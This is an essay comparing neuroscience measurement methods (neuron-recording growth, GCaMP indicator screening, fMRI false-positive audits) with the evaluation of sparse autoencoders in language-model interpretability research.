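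In 2011, Stevenson and Kording expected scientists to be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once within roughly 15 years. They thought existing microwire arrays and rapid advances in microscopes made this feasible. At their rate of growth, the forecast implies a starting point of about 250 neurons. By 2024, electrodes could record about 1,000 neurons almost routinely, as forecast, thanks in part to Neuropixels, which didn't exist in 2011. Optical imaging had reached a million neurons in a mouse, about a tenth of its cortex.

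The same formula becomes much less useful over longer periods. Going from 1,000 neurons to the roughly ten million in a mouse's cortex requires a little over 13 doublings, which would take 98 years at the original pace and 48 at a doubling time of 3.6 years. Urai and colleagues give a similarly wide range for recording every neuron in a mouse's brain, between two decades and a century. Kording found the trend far too slow. "We'll all be dead before we can record even part of a mouse brain," he said in an article on Caltech's website.

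### Whether more neurons improve prediction

Stevenson and Kording also tested what the extra neurons were good for. They used recordings from the motor and visual cortex and tried to predict when each neuron would spike. A model of the kind they used gives neuron *i* the firing rate

*λ*ᵢ = exp(*b*ᵢ + Σₖ *a*ᵢₖ*x*ₖ + Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*n*ⱼ)

where *b*ᵢ is a baseline, the *x*ₖ describe the outside world (the direction of a hand movement, for example) and the *n*ⱼ are the activities of the other recorded neurons. The weights *a* and *w* come from fitting the model to data.

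The traditional approach leaves out the last sum and treats each neuron separately, so recording more neurons doesn't improve the prediction for any one of them. When Stevenson and Kording included the last sum, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so each doubling added about the same amount. Since a doubling took 7.4 years, the exponential growth in recorded neurons would have produced only linear growth in accuracy.

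Stevenson and Kording expected accuracy to level off once scientists had recorded most of the inputs that matter to a neuron. *Functional Connectivity and Tuning Curves in Populations of Simultaneously Recorded Neurons* (Stevenson, London and colleagues, 2012) examined ten datasets from six brain areas, each with at least 30 neurons. Accuracy rose quickly and then flattened towards a maximum in the cortex, but rose in roughly a straight line in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation.

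In most of the datasets, the activity of 10 to 30 other neurons predicted a neuron's spikes better than the stimulus or movement did. To test whether this was just because the neurons were responding to the same events, the researchers shuffled the trials separately for each neuron. This kept each neuron's average response to each stimulus or movement but destroyed its moment-to-moment coordination with the other neurons, and the advantage disappeared.

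Recording more neurons can also change how scientists interpret the ones they had already recorded. Suppose neuron 1 responds to movement and drives neurons 2 and 3. Someone who records only neuron 2 will conclude that it responds to movement too. If they also record neuron 1 and include it in their model, they can attribute neuron 2's spikes to neuron 1 instead. In the real data, interactions between neurons accounted for 10% to 70% of the variation that researchers would otherwise have attributed to the outside world.

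Better prediction was a real gain, but it revealed little about the wiring. A large weight *w*ᵢⱼ doesn't mean that one neuron is connected to another, because both may receive input from a third neuron that nobody recorded. Stevenson and colleagues thought it unlikely that many of their pairs were directly connected.

### What the count leaves out

Record neuron counts may be a poor guide to ordinary experiments. Simons Foundation's *Coming Soon* (2017) describes a graduate student, Jason Chung, facing an 18-hour operation to implant more than 1,000 electrodes in one rat's brain. Most labs could not work that way. Neuropixels probably mattered more for making large recordings easy than for the size of the largest one, which a graph of records doesn't show.

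Recording from more sites doesn't always yield more neurons. Neuropixels 2.0 can connect two sites to each channel to record from 768 sites with 384 channels. In four comparisons, this yielded 168 usable neurons in total, while recording the two sets of sites one after the other yielded 631. Mixing the signals made spikes harder to detect. The method is still useful for covering a longer stretch of brain at once.

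Recording 1,000 neurons with electrodes isn't equivalent to recording 1,000 with imaging. Imaging shows where the cells are but doesn't give precise spike times. Spike sorting of electrode recordings also tends to miss neurons with small or infrequent spikes, so the recorded neurons aren't a random sample.

Even with recordings of tens of thousands of neurons, scientists have gotten very different answers about how much of the visual cortex responds to what an animal sees. Urai and colleagues compare three large studies of the mouse visual cortex. In a Neuropixels study of about 30,000 neurons across the brain, only about 18% of those in the primary visual cortex responded to striped patterns. Another Neuropixels study used a wider variety of images and found visual responses in up to 70% of neurons. A third team showed mice the same images as the second study but recorded about 60,000 neurons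 with calcium imaging, and found that many didn't respond to visual stimuli at all.

Recording more neurons may also yield redundant data. The Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question* (2017) gives the example of 100 neurons whose activity is so coordinated that 20 numbers can describe it accurately. A scientist who wanted only those 20 numbers might gain little from recording another 100 neurons of the same kind.

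Some discoveries depend on recording many neurons at once. When a rat rests, for example, cells in its hippocampus can replay the sequence in which they fired during an earlier experience. Scientists can see this only by comparing the timing of many cells within tens of milliseconds. Large recordings also showed that small movements such as fidgeting affect activity across much of the brain, even while a trained animal is concentrating on a task. Few people had expected the effect to be so strong.

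Urai and colleagues are optimistic about such work, but they don't think recording many neurons will be enough to explain the brain, even with good measurements of behaviour and a connectome. Kording made a similar point in 2011, predicting that the bottleneck would shift from obtaining data to interpreting it.

### A growth curve for artificial networks

Researchers with a model's files can record every unit from the start, so interpretability didn't have to work up from one neuron to a thousand as neuroscience did. Their situation is closer to that of neuroscientists who study roundworms or young zebrafish. Microscopes can already record most of the neurons in those animals' brains at once, but much of the activity remains unexplained.

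The models that researchers study have grown quickly, but their size measures how much there is to explain, so it isn't a good counterpart to the number of recorded neurons. The number of features is also an imperfect counterpart, because researchers choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary before they train it. Anthropic's count of 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet therefore partly reflects how much computing the company was willing to pay for.

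Researchers could plot a more informative curve by following Stevenson and Kording's second test. They would use a growing number of one model's features to predict its behaviour on new inputs, and see how accuracy changes. If accuracy flattened early, as it did in the cortex, larger dictionaries wouldn't help much. To measure progress from year to year, they would also have to keep the model and the test the same. They would then be studying an old model long after better ones had appeared, which is a drawback for a field that wants to understand the newest systems.

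## Engineering calcium indicators against a fixed test

For more than a decade, engineers have used a nearly fixed test to improve calcium indicators. They make cultured neurons fire a known number of spikes, measure how much the indicator brightens, and run older indicators through the same procedure. With this test they have made GCaMP indicators many times more sensitive and several times faster.

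### How an indicator responds to a spike

GCaMP combines three pieces of protein. The middle piece is a green fluorescent protein whose original ends engineers have joined together, cutting it open instead near the part that glows. One of the new ends carries calmodulin, which binds calcium, and the other carries a short fragment called M13. When a neuron spikes and calcium enters, up to four calcium ions attach to each calmodulin, which then binds M13. Chen, Wardill and colleagues (2013), in *Ultra-sensitive fluorescent proteins for imaging neuronal activity*, explain that the resulting change of shape alters the chemical surroundings of the glowing part and makes it brighter.

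A cell's raw brightness depends on how much indicator it has made, so researchers report the change relative to the resting level:

ΔF/F₀ = (F − F₀)/F₀

If a cell's brightness on the camera is 200 at rest and 250 after a spike, ΔF/F₀ is (250 − 200)/200 = 0.25, or 25%. An engineer could double this value by halving the resting brightness to 100 and keeping the rise at 50, but the cell would be harder to find under the microscope. The response also has to stand out from noise. If the resting signal fluctuates with a standard deviation of 5%, a 25% response gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 5.

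Engineers track several quantities, including how fast an indicator's glow rises and fades and how many spikes it takes to reach maximum brightness. Improving one often worsens another. An indicator that binds calcium more tightly responds more strongly to one spike, but it saturates sooner, so a busy neuron and a very busy one look equally bright.

### Choosing what to test on

A convenient test can pick the wrong winners. While developing GCaMP3, Tian, Hires and colleagues (2009), in *Imaging neural activity in worms, flies and mice with improved GCaMP*, first screened mutants in the contents of broken-open bacteria. This was fast, but the scores correlated only weakly with results from more intact preparations. They switched to human kidney cells, in which a dose of acetylcholine raised the calcium level. Calcium changes in most such cells are slower and larger than in neurons, so for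 GCaMP6 Chen and colleagues tested the variants in neurons themselves:

1. They used the protein's known structure to choose places where a change might help, and made mutants with different amino acids there.
2. They put each variant into rat neurons growing in a separate well, along with a red protein that showed how strongly the cells were producing the new genes.
3. They added drugs to stop the neurons from exciting each other, then triggered spikes with electrical pulses. A separate voltage indicator confirmed that each pulse caused exactly one spike.
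4. They filmed 10 to 100 neurons at a time and calculated each one's ΔF/F₀, signal-to-noise ratio, speed and resting brightness.
5. They combined the best mutations and tested the combinations in the same way.
6. They tried the winners in flies, zebrafish and mice. In the mice, they also held a glass pipette against some of the neurons to record their spikes electrically during imaging.

Over the years, the lab moved from 24 wells per plate to 96 and began delivering genes with electric pulses instead of viruses. It kept the results comparable by including older indicators as controls. In *Fast and sensitive GCaMP calcium indicators for imaging neural populations* (2023), Zhang, Rózsa and colleagues compared the jGCaMP8 indicators with 283 wells of GCaMP6s and 294 of jGCaMP7f.

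The test also has limited precision. Eight wells per variant were enough to detect a doubling of the response to one spike, according to *Genetically-Encoded Neuronal Indicator and Effector (GENIE) Project* (2015), a plan from Janelia, the research institute where most of this work took place. The screen could therefore detect large improvements reliably but would have missed many small ones.

### From GCaMP to jGCaMP8

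Junichi Nakai, Masamichi Ohkura and Keiji Imoto introduced the first GCaMP in 2001. It and GCaMP2 gave weak signals, and Tian and colleagues found that some worms carrying either of them behaved abnormally. The main generations since then are these:

| Indicator | Variants screened | Main gain | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCaMP3 (2009) | Small libraries | Two to five times GCaMP2's response in mouse brain slices | Little change in speed; single spikes unreliable in awake mice |
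| GCaMP6 (2013) | 447 in neurons | 6s: seven times GCaMP5G's response to a few spikes; 6f: twice as fast to rise | The most sensitive version is the slowest |
| jGCaMP7 (2019) | 500 planned for 2016–18 | 7s: the most sensitive indicator before jGCaMP8 | The fast version is less sensitive |
| jGCaMP8 (2023) | 813 in neurons | 8f: rises more than three times as fast as 7f; 8s: single spikes about twice as detectable as with 7s | The more sensitive versions saturate after fewer spikes |

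The GCaMP6 screen shows how hard it was to gain speed without losing sensitivity. Of 348 single mutations, 43 gave a clearly larger response to one spike than GCaMP3. Another mutation made the indicator about four times faster but halved its response. Other groups met the same difficulty. *Design and mechanistic insight into ultrafast calcium indicators* describes a version of GCaMP6f fast enough in principle to separate 100 spikes a second. Its response was too weak to detect a single spike in the dendrites (a neuron's input branches) where its developers tested it.

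Zhang and colleagues made more progress by replacing M13. They tried 29 other fragments that bind calmodulin, and 20 produced a working sensor. All 20 brightened less than GCaMP6s at high calcium, so a screen for sensitivity alone would have rejected them, but several were much faster. The team made about 5,600 variants of the two best designs, tested them as purified protein, and then tested only a few dozen in neurons. After further rounds of mutation guided by a new crystal structure, 19% of the 813 variants tested in neurons responded more strongly to one spike than jGCaMP7f did, and nearly half brightened faster.

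This work counts as compounding because it reused earlier designs and methods. The engineers put the first replacements into GCaMP6s and took the idea of replacing M13 from XCaMP, a rival indicator about ten times dimmer than jGCaMP8 in the mouse cortex. The test outside neurons was also useful again, because this time they used it only to discard weak candidates and made the final choice using the test in neurons.

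*Precise calcium-to-spike inference using biophysical generative models*, a later paper, supports most of the claimed progress. It compares three fast indicators in the same type of cell from the cerebellum. One spike produced a ΔF/F₀ of 29% with GCaMP6f, 34% with jGCaMP7f and 59% with jGCaMP8f. The signal-to-noise ratios were 1.4, 1.3 and 5.6, and the rise times were 18, 14 and 3 milliseconds. In these cells, most of the improvement on every measure came between jGCaMP7f and jGCaMP8f.

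*PinkyCaMP*, a 2026 paper on a new red indicator, describes jGCaMP8 as the culmination of the line of green indicators. Red light penetrates tissue more deeply, and red indicators are easier to combine with optogenetic proteins that respond to blue light. But they still lag behind green indicators because they have been dimmer and less stable.

### What a dedicated team added

GENIE is a project at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. Its mandate is to turn existing prototypes into the best available tools for recording from living animals. In 2015 it listed a seven-member steering committee and six research staff, including specialists in cloning, protein chemistry, and imaging flies and mice.

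Materials were cheap, at about $30 to make one mutation and about $6 to test a variant, so 500 variants would have cost roughly $18,000 before labour. The limit was how quickly people could make and test them. GENIE raised its rate from about one variant a day in December 2010 to 4.5 a day in October 2015, which would cut the time for a screen the size of GCaMP6's from well over a year to about 100 days.

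GENIE also gave other labs early access to its indicators. Its policy was to send new DNA, viruses and flies to public repositories about nine months after discovery, even if no paper had appeared. GCaMP5 was available for almost a year before publication, and Zhang and colleagues announced jGCaMP8 online in November 2020, more than two years before their paper came out. By October 2015, one repository had received 792 requests for GCaMP6s.

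Janelia's *Unleashing the GENIE* (2025) argues that a single lab probably could not have done this. Glenn Turner, the project's director, says many sensors that look good as biochemical tools never become useful in animals. Jeremy Hasseman, who manages the screening, says the remaining work takes more hours than any Janelia lab is set up to spend or wants to spend. This is plausible because a lab that has invented a sensor usually gains more from inventing another than from testing hundreds of small changes to the first.

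But Janelia is describing its own project, and small groups also achieved a lot. *Genetically Encoded Green Fluorescent Ca2+ Indicators with Improved Detectability* (Ohkura, Sasaki and colleagues, 2012) presented two indicators that detected every single spike in brain slices, seven months before the GCaMP6 paper. They were named G-CaMP6 and G-CaMP8 but are separate from Janelia's indicators. The first GCaMP and XCaMP also came from outside Janelia. GENIE's advantage was probably less in having ideas than in testing them on a large scale, across several species, and getting the results to other labs.

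Large screens don't overcome every obstacle. By 2015 GENIE had also tested more than 4,000 variants of a voltage indicator, about nine times as many as for GCaMP6. Voltage indicators must sit in the cell's membrane. Janelia estimated that about 10,000 molecules would fit in the membrane around a cell body, compared with ten million calcium indicator molecules inside it. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues still expected scientists to use calcium indicators for most imaging of spikes in large populations of neurons.

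### Faults that the screen did not reveal

The neurons in the screen live in a dish for a short time, but an animal may carry an indicator for months. When researchers deliver GCaMP with a virus, the indicator's concentration keeps rising and can eventually damage cells. Tian and colleagues found that some neurons with too much GCaMP3 had glowing nuclei and abnormal calcium signals. These neurons were easy to see and exclude.

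One proposed solution was to breed mice that make a steady amount of indicator. Janelia reported in 2015 that neurons in its GCaMP6 mice showed no signs of damage. Two years later, Nicholas Steinmetz and colleagues reported in *Aberrant Cortical Activity in Multiple GCaMP6-Expressing Transgenic Mouse Lines* that several labs had observed large bursts of activity, resembling those in epilepsy, in some lines made by a different genetic method. Most affected mice behaved normally and many of their neurons' responses looked normal, so researchers could easily have collected data from these animals without noticing the problem. Inspecting cells for damage would not have revealed it.

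jGCaMP8 itself has another fault. In *Photoswitching alters fluorescence readout of jGCaMP8 Ca2+ indicators tethered to Orai1 channels*, Dynes, Yeromin and Cahalan (2023) found that its fluorescence could fall rapidly while calcium stayed level, and they made a mutant of jGCaMP8f without the fault. A screen based on short bursts of spikes could easily miss the fault, because calcium is rising or falling for most of the test.

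Imaging and electrical recording can give different pictures of the same brain area, which is the most serious difficulty for interpreting experiments. Chen and colleagues detected 99% of single spikes with GCaMP6s, but in nine cells, with the microscope zoomed in on an area 30 micrometres wide. To record a population, they imaged an area 250 micrometres wide at a quarter of the speed. In *Relationship between simultaneously recorded spiking activity and fluorescence signal*, Huang, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021) recorded spikes and fluorescence together in GCaMP6 mice. They found that under conditions typical of population imaging, researchers would often detect fewer than 10% of single spikes.

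Joshua Siegle and colleagues compared the two methods on a larger scale in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging and electrophysiology* (2021). They showed awake mice the same images and recorded from the visual cortex with either GCaMP6f or high-density recording probes. The probe recordings showed a larger share of responsive neurons, while imaging made neurons look more selective about what they responded to. When the team converted the recorded spikes into the fluorescence they should have produced, the results moved closer together, so part of the disagreement came from the indicator. To match the share of responsive neurons, they also had to leave out cells with few events or with signals mixed in from neighbours.

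Better indicators can therefore change what scientists believe about neurons. Chen and colleagues found three times as many responsive cells in the mouse visual cortex with GCaMP6s as with GCaMP5G. The neurons hadn't changed, so an estimate of how many cells respond, based on the older indicator, would have been far too low. Scientists could discover this because they had another way to record spikes.

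### Sparse autoencoders and the missing spike

Researchers have designed many versions of the sparse autoencoder in a few years, usually judging them by two proxies: how few features are active at once, and how well those features reconstruct the model's activations. One measure of reconstruction is

(H* − H₀)/(H − H₀)

where *H* is the model's error in predicting the next token, *H** is its error when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, and *H*₀ is its error when zeros replace them. If the errors are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the score is (2.4 − 10)/(2.0 − 10) = 0.95, so the reconstruction preserves 95% of what the activations contribute to prediction.

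A dictionary can score very well on both proxies while its features are useless. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly, using one feature for each, and still explain nothing. Real dictionaries have a milder version of this problem, called feature absorption. A feature for words starting with S may respond to 95% of them and miss the rest because other features respond to those words instead. This makes the dictionary sparser but the feature misleading.

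SAEBench scores each autoencoder on eight measures. These include reconstruction, how well single features match known concepts, whether a language model can use a feature's written description to predict when the feature will be active, and whether researchers can change one concept without disturbing others. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types, mostly on two small open models, and measured them all the same way.

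Better proxy scores did not reliably mean better performance. The "Matryoshka" type, which learns broad and narrow features together, was slightly worse than some others at reconstruction, but at the usual levels of sparsity it came first on five of the eight measures, by 30% to 40% on some of them. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and made individual features easier to describe, but for most types they made absorption worse and concepts harder to isolate. An engineer who chose by reconstruction alone would have rejected the best design for several practical purposes, much as a screen for brightness alone would have rejected the fragments that led to jGCaMP8.

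Nearly every newer type of autoencoder beat the original on most measures, but on several tasks, simpler methods that don't use autoencoders did better than all of them. *CE-Bench (2025)*, a later benchmark, uses pairs of contrasting stories to score how interpretable features are. Testing takes less compute because it doesn't need a language model as judge, but the benchmark doesn't show whether more interpretable features are more useful.

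SAEBench has tested about as many designs as GENIE's screen, and it takes only an hour or two per autoencoder. But it has no counterpart to the known spike, because nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses. GENIE's engineers knew exactly what had happened inside the cell before they looked at the indicator. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for this knowledge.

Researchers can train a model on written records of chess or Othello games and check whether its features match the pieces on the board. The true position is known after every move, but a model trained only on game moves is much simpler than one trained on ordinary text.

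For a narrow task, researchers can use labelled examples to build a dictionary of the features they expect, then compare an autoencoder's features with it. This dictionary is a useful standard as long as the model divides up the task the way the researchers assumed.

An editor should be able to change one fact in a model without changing related ones, such as making it place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. SAEBench tests this by transferring feature values from Tokyo to Paris and checking both answers.

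Researchers deliberately bias a probing classifier by training it to recognise people's professions from a model's activations, using examples in which profession and gender are correlated, so it learns to rely on both. They then set a small number of gender-related features to zero. If those features isolate gender well, the classifier should become more accurate about profession.

Planting the bias comes closest to triggering a spike, because the researchers create the effect they later look for. But the bias is in the classifier rather than the language model. A good score shows that the features separate gender from profession, though the language model may not use either the way the classifier does.

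These tests also need a control like the voltage indicator that confirmed each spike. Matryoshka autoencoders lost their advantage on the planted-bias test in Pythia-160M, the smaller of the two main models. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that this model represents professions and demographic groups only weakly, in which case the test is a poor measure of the autoencoder. Before scoring dictionaries on whether they capture a concept, researchers could intervene on the model to check that it uses that concept. They would still test only the concepts they thought to label, which are a small fraction of what a language model represents.

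## Auditing brain imaging for false positives

Engineers can test a calcium indicator against a known number of triggered spikes. fMRI has no equivalent test because it is much harder to trigger a known amount of activity in a volunteer's brain. Researchers can instead run their whole analysis on scans that contain no effect. These null controls, along with reviews of published papers, exposed serious errors in the way many labs analysed their scans.

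### What the scanner measures

An fMRI scanner aligns protons in the body with a strong magnet, knocks them out of line with a radio pulse and measures the energy they give off as they recover. Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in blood, affects this measurement differently when it has lost its oxygen. Researchers call the resulting signal BOLD, short for blood-oxygen-level-dependent.

When neurons in a region become more active, they use more oxygen, but blood flow usually rises by even more, according to *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI*. What matters is the fraction of the delivered oxygen that the tissue extracts:

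*E* = *M* / (*F* × *C*)

where *M* is the rate of oxygen use, *F* is blood flow and *C* is the oxygen content of the arriving blood. Suppose *E* is 40% at rest. If oxygen use rises by 10% and flow by 30%, *E* falls to 0.40 × 1.10/1.30, or about 34%. More of the haemoglobin keeps its oxygen, and the BOLD signal goes up.

The signal peaks roughly five seconds after a brief stimulus and takes longer than that to fade. It is also coarse. The neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis calculates that a typical voxel holds about 5.5 million neurons, according to Science News' *Trawling the brain*. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations* explains that BOLD tracks the input a region receives and processes more closely than the spikes it sends out.

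To find the regions that respond to a task, researchers fit the same model to every voxel separately:

*y*(*t*) = *βx*(*t*) + *c* + *ε*(*t*)

Here *y* is the voxel's signal, *c* is its baseline, *ε* is noise, and *x* is the timing of the task, delayed and smoothed to match the blood's slow response. If the estimate of *β* is large compared with its margin of error, the researchers colour in the voxel on the brain image.

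### One test for every voxel

"Large" usually means that the *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the task has no effect, is below a threshold. According to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, early fMRI studies commonly used 0.001, which is 50 times stricter than the usual 0.05. That is strict for one test, but a typical scanned volume has 130,000 voxels. If none of them responds to the task, about 130,000 × 0.001 = 130 will still pass by chance, including about 60 of the 60,000 or so voxels that cover a human brain.

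The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of even one false positive below 5% would require a *p*-value under 0.05/130,000, or about 0.0000004, at each voxel. This is too strict for fMRI, because neighbouring voxels have similar signals and don't amount to 130,000 independent tests. Other methods adjust the threshold to suit the estimated smoothness of the image. A more lenient approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported voxels that are false positives.

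Many labs kept an uncorrected threshold and ignored any active patch smaller than, say, ten voxels. But in simulations of pure noise, a threshold of 0.005 with a ten-voxel minimum produced "significant" patches almost every time.

Meanwhile, the field grew very fast. By one estimate, scientists had published about 23,000 fMRI studies by January 2018. By 2009, they had already claimed to have found the brain regions behind musical ability, fairness, tennis skill and a preference for Coke or Pepsi.

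### The dead salmon

Craig Bennett and his colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a scanner and presented the results at a conference in 2009. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* describes how they showed the fish 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The photographs came in 12 blocks of ten seconds, each followed by 12 seconds of rest. The team then used standard software to compare the signal during photographs and rest, with a threshold of 0.001 and a minimum patch of three voxels.

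The analysis found one active cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. Both clusters disappeared when the team applied either of two standard corrections, even when it raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

A single fish is enough to show that a common procedure could indicate activity where there was none, but not how often published findings are false. To see how common the procedure was, Bennett and colleagues checked papers from 2008 in five journals. Overall, 347 of 490 papers had corrected for multiple comparisons, with rates between 60% and 75% in each journal. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had. Every major software package already included a correction, and Bennett and colleagues suspected that researchers didn't use it because they didn't want to lose their results.

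People often cite the salmon study as evidence that fMRI itself is unreliable. *Go Figure*, a 2025 paper on scientific images, calls this a misreading and attributes it partly to the study's only figure, which shows the clusters found before correction but not the corrected result, in which none remained.

Researchers can run a similar control on their own volunteers. Bradley Schlaggar and colleagues found 13 brain regions in which men and women differed during a language task, Science News reported. When they shuffled the volunteers into mixed groups and compared those, 14 regions differed, so the original 13 were not evidence of sex differences.

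### Choosing voxels by their results

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces the number of false positive voxels, but it doesn't stop researchers from overestimating how strongly a voxel responds. In 2009 Edward Vul, Hal Pashler and colleagues examined studies that linked brain activity to emotion, personality and social behaviour, many of which reported surprisingly high correlations. They found that in 28 of 53 papers, researchers had selected voxels that correlated strongly with some measure, then reported the correlation in those same voxels.

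With 16 volunteers, a correlation must exceed about 0.74 to reach a *p*-value of 0.001. A lab that keeps only the voxels that pass this threshold will therefore report an average correlation above 0.74, even if the true correlation is zero everywhere and the voxels passed by luck. A correlation that large would account for more than half of the variation between people.

The remedy is to choose voxels with one part of the data and measure the effect in another. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues found similar circular reasoning in 42% of the fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. The region in a circular analysis may well respond, but more weakly than the paper reports. Small samples make the exaggeration worse because a correlation must be higher to pass the significance threshold.

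### Pretend tasks and real brains

In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) ran the most thorough null control, using public scans of healthy volunteers who lay still with no task. They analysed the scans as if the volunteers had been doing a task, with made-up timings. They then drew random groups and tested for an effect in one group or a difference between two. Any significant result was a false positive. They ran three million group analyses, using the three main software packages and an alternative that makes fewer assumptions.

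The methods were set to allow false positives in 5% of analyses. The actual rate was slightly lower for tests of individual voxels but often much higher for tests of clusters, reaching up to 70%.

A cluster test first marks every voxel whose p-value is below a fairly lenient threshold, such as 0.01 or 0.001, then checks whether any connected group of marked voxels is larger than expected by chance. To calculate the size expected by chance, the three packages used a theory that assumed the similarity between voxels falls off with distance along a bell curve, and at the same rate all over the brain. In real scans, distant voxels are more alike than the bell curve allows, and some areas are smoother than others. Large clusters therefore arise by chance more often than the theory predicts, especially with the 0.01 threshold.

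The alternative was a permutation test. To compare two groups, the software shuffles people between them many times and records the largest cluster each time. A cluster in the unshuffled data counts as significant only if it is larger than 95% of those. The test doesn't need assumptions about how smooth the data are, and it gave the intended 5% false-positive rate in all the two-group comparisons. It sometimes failed to do so in tests of a single group.

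Critics raised several objections:

- Some argued that the pretend tasks were unrealistic, or that resting volunteers might share some real pattern of activity that happened to match the timings. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, responded with two pretend tasks instead of one, longer rests, and in one version a different random timing for each person. The false positives remained, and random timings made them slightly more common if anything.
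- Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, replied that cluster tests fail only with a lenient first threshold, and that the theory's limits there were already well known. Friston's group develops one of the three packages. The reply is mostly right about the threshold, though with the stricter one Eklund and colleagues still found error rates above 5% in some of their data.
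- Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on *Cluster failure*, showed that the results also depend heavily on the voxel size to which researchers resample their scans, which the original study had left at its default.

Eklund and colleagues also worked out why the permutation test had failed for single groups. In many volunteers scanned in Oulu, Finland, the signal from a large vein at the top of the head lined up with the made-up timings. This effect cancels out only when two groups are compared. The team tried several statistical fixes without consistent success. The test worked once they cleaned the scans with software they had retrained on Oulu data and tested for both increases and decreases.

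The original paper concluded that its results cast doubt on the validity of "some 40,000 fMRI studies". *Are FMRI Data Analysis Methods Reliable?* (Reimers, 2016) pointed out that this was almost all of those in print. Nichols asked the journal to correct statements that had led to alarming headlines. The journal at first refused, Discover (2016) reported, but published a correction later that year. In 2018 Eklund and colleagues estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 studies, or 11%, had used the most problematic kind of cluster test.

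Even those 2,500 studies aren't necessarily wrong. Suppose 1,000 labs each look for an effect, 700 of the effects are real, and the labs detect all 700. If the method gives a false positive in half of the other 300 cases, 150 of the 850 published findings, or 18%, will be false. The share would be much higher if fewer effects were real, and nobody knows how many are. Eklund and colleagues suggest treating results that barely passed the threshold with great scepticism, while large clusters with very low *p*-values might remain significant under a better analysis. In most cases nobody can check, because the labs never shared their scans.

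Some research areas look much worse than average. *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia* reviews scans of people recovering language after a stroke. Of 204 analyses that tested voxels across the brain, only 36 handled multiple comparisons well or with minor limitations, and those came from seven studies. Another 46 used reasonable methods that researchers now know to inflate false positives. Most of the rest had no sound correction.

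### Different analysts and different meanings

A null control tests one way of analysing the data, but researchers have many to choose from. In 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported that research groups analysing the same dataset to answer the same question reached different results (recounted in Méloux et al., 2025, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*). This can happen even if every group's method has the right error rate, because the methods may differ in which weak effects they detect. A reader who sees only one group's paper can't tell how much the result depended on that group's analysis choices.

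A correct map of activity can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Russell Poldrack, a neuroscientist, has criticised what he calls reverse inference, in which researchers see activity in a region and infer what the person was thinking or feeling. The insula, for example, is active when people judge fairness, but it also responds to pain, taste, speech and memory. By Bayes' rule,

P(fairness | insula) = P(insula | fairness) × P(fairness) / P(insula)

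Suppose the insula is active in 80% of fairness judgements and 40% of other mental tasks, and that one task in ten is a fairness judgement. Then the probability that a task is a fairness judgement, given that the insula is active, is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.36), or only 18%.

In 2007 Marco Iacoboni and colleagues wrote in the New York Times about brain scans of undecided voters. They concluded from activity in one region that some voters were fighting unacknowledged impulses to like Hillary Clinton. Poldrack and 16 other neuroscientists replied that these claims went too far. Iacoboni defended reverse inference as useful if readers understand that it gives only a probability. His defense is fair, but the article gave no probability, and calculating one requires knowing how often the region is active when people do other things.

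### When blood oxygen and metabolism disagree

None of these audits tested whether the BOLD signal itself reflects neural activity. In January 2009, Yevgeniy Sirotin and Aniruddha Das reported that the signal could mislead. They recorded neurons and blood flow at the same place in the brains of monkeys watching a dot appear and disappear. When the dot appeared, neurons fired and blood flow rose. But blood flow also changed markedly when the monkeys expected a dot that never came, although the neurons there stayed silent.

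*BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) compared BOLD with the energy that brain tissue uses and reported that the two can move in opposite directions. The formula for oxygen extraction shows how. If oxygen use rises by 10% but blood flow by only 5%, *E* goes from 40% to about 42%. The blood leaving the tissue then carries less oxygen, so the BOLD signal falls even though the tissue is using more energy. Someone reading the scan in the usual way would conclude that the region had become less active.

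*Task-evoked deactivations* reports a similar mismatch between BOLD and the use of glucose, the brain's main fuel. During a demanding task, glucose use clearly rose in 45 of 248 regions, including the visual cortex and left prefrontal cortex, where BOLD also rose. But glucose use also rose in the right lateral prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate, where BOLD stayed the same or fell. Scientists still disagree about what a falling BOLD signal means. Recordings often link it to inhibition, but it may sometimes accompany a large increase in neural activity, as in a seizure.

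No correction for multiple comparisons would catch this problem. The signal in these regions really does change with the task, so it should pass a permutation test. Researchers can discover it only by measuring metabolism or spikes in some other way.

### Reforms and surviving findings

The statistical problems were the easiest to fix. All three main packages now support permutation tests for groups, and researchers know how to choose voxels with one set of data and measure them with another. Researchers' habits changed more slowly than the software. Of 241 studies published between 2007 and 2012, 41% reported no formal correction, according to *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*. That rate is no better than the one Bennett and colleagues found in papers from 2008, although the two surveys chose their papers differently.

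Some fMRI findings have held up when scientists tested them with other tools. fMRI shows that the visual cortex responds to what people see, and electrode recordings and glucose measurements show the same. In the 1990s, Nancy Kanwisher used fMRI to identify a patch of human cortex that responds more to faces than to other objects. Other researchers used fMRI to find similar patches in monkeys, put electrodes into one, and found that nearly all the neurons they recorded there preferred faces. This is a clear example of compounding, because the later group used fMRI results to decide where to put its electrodes.

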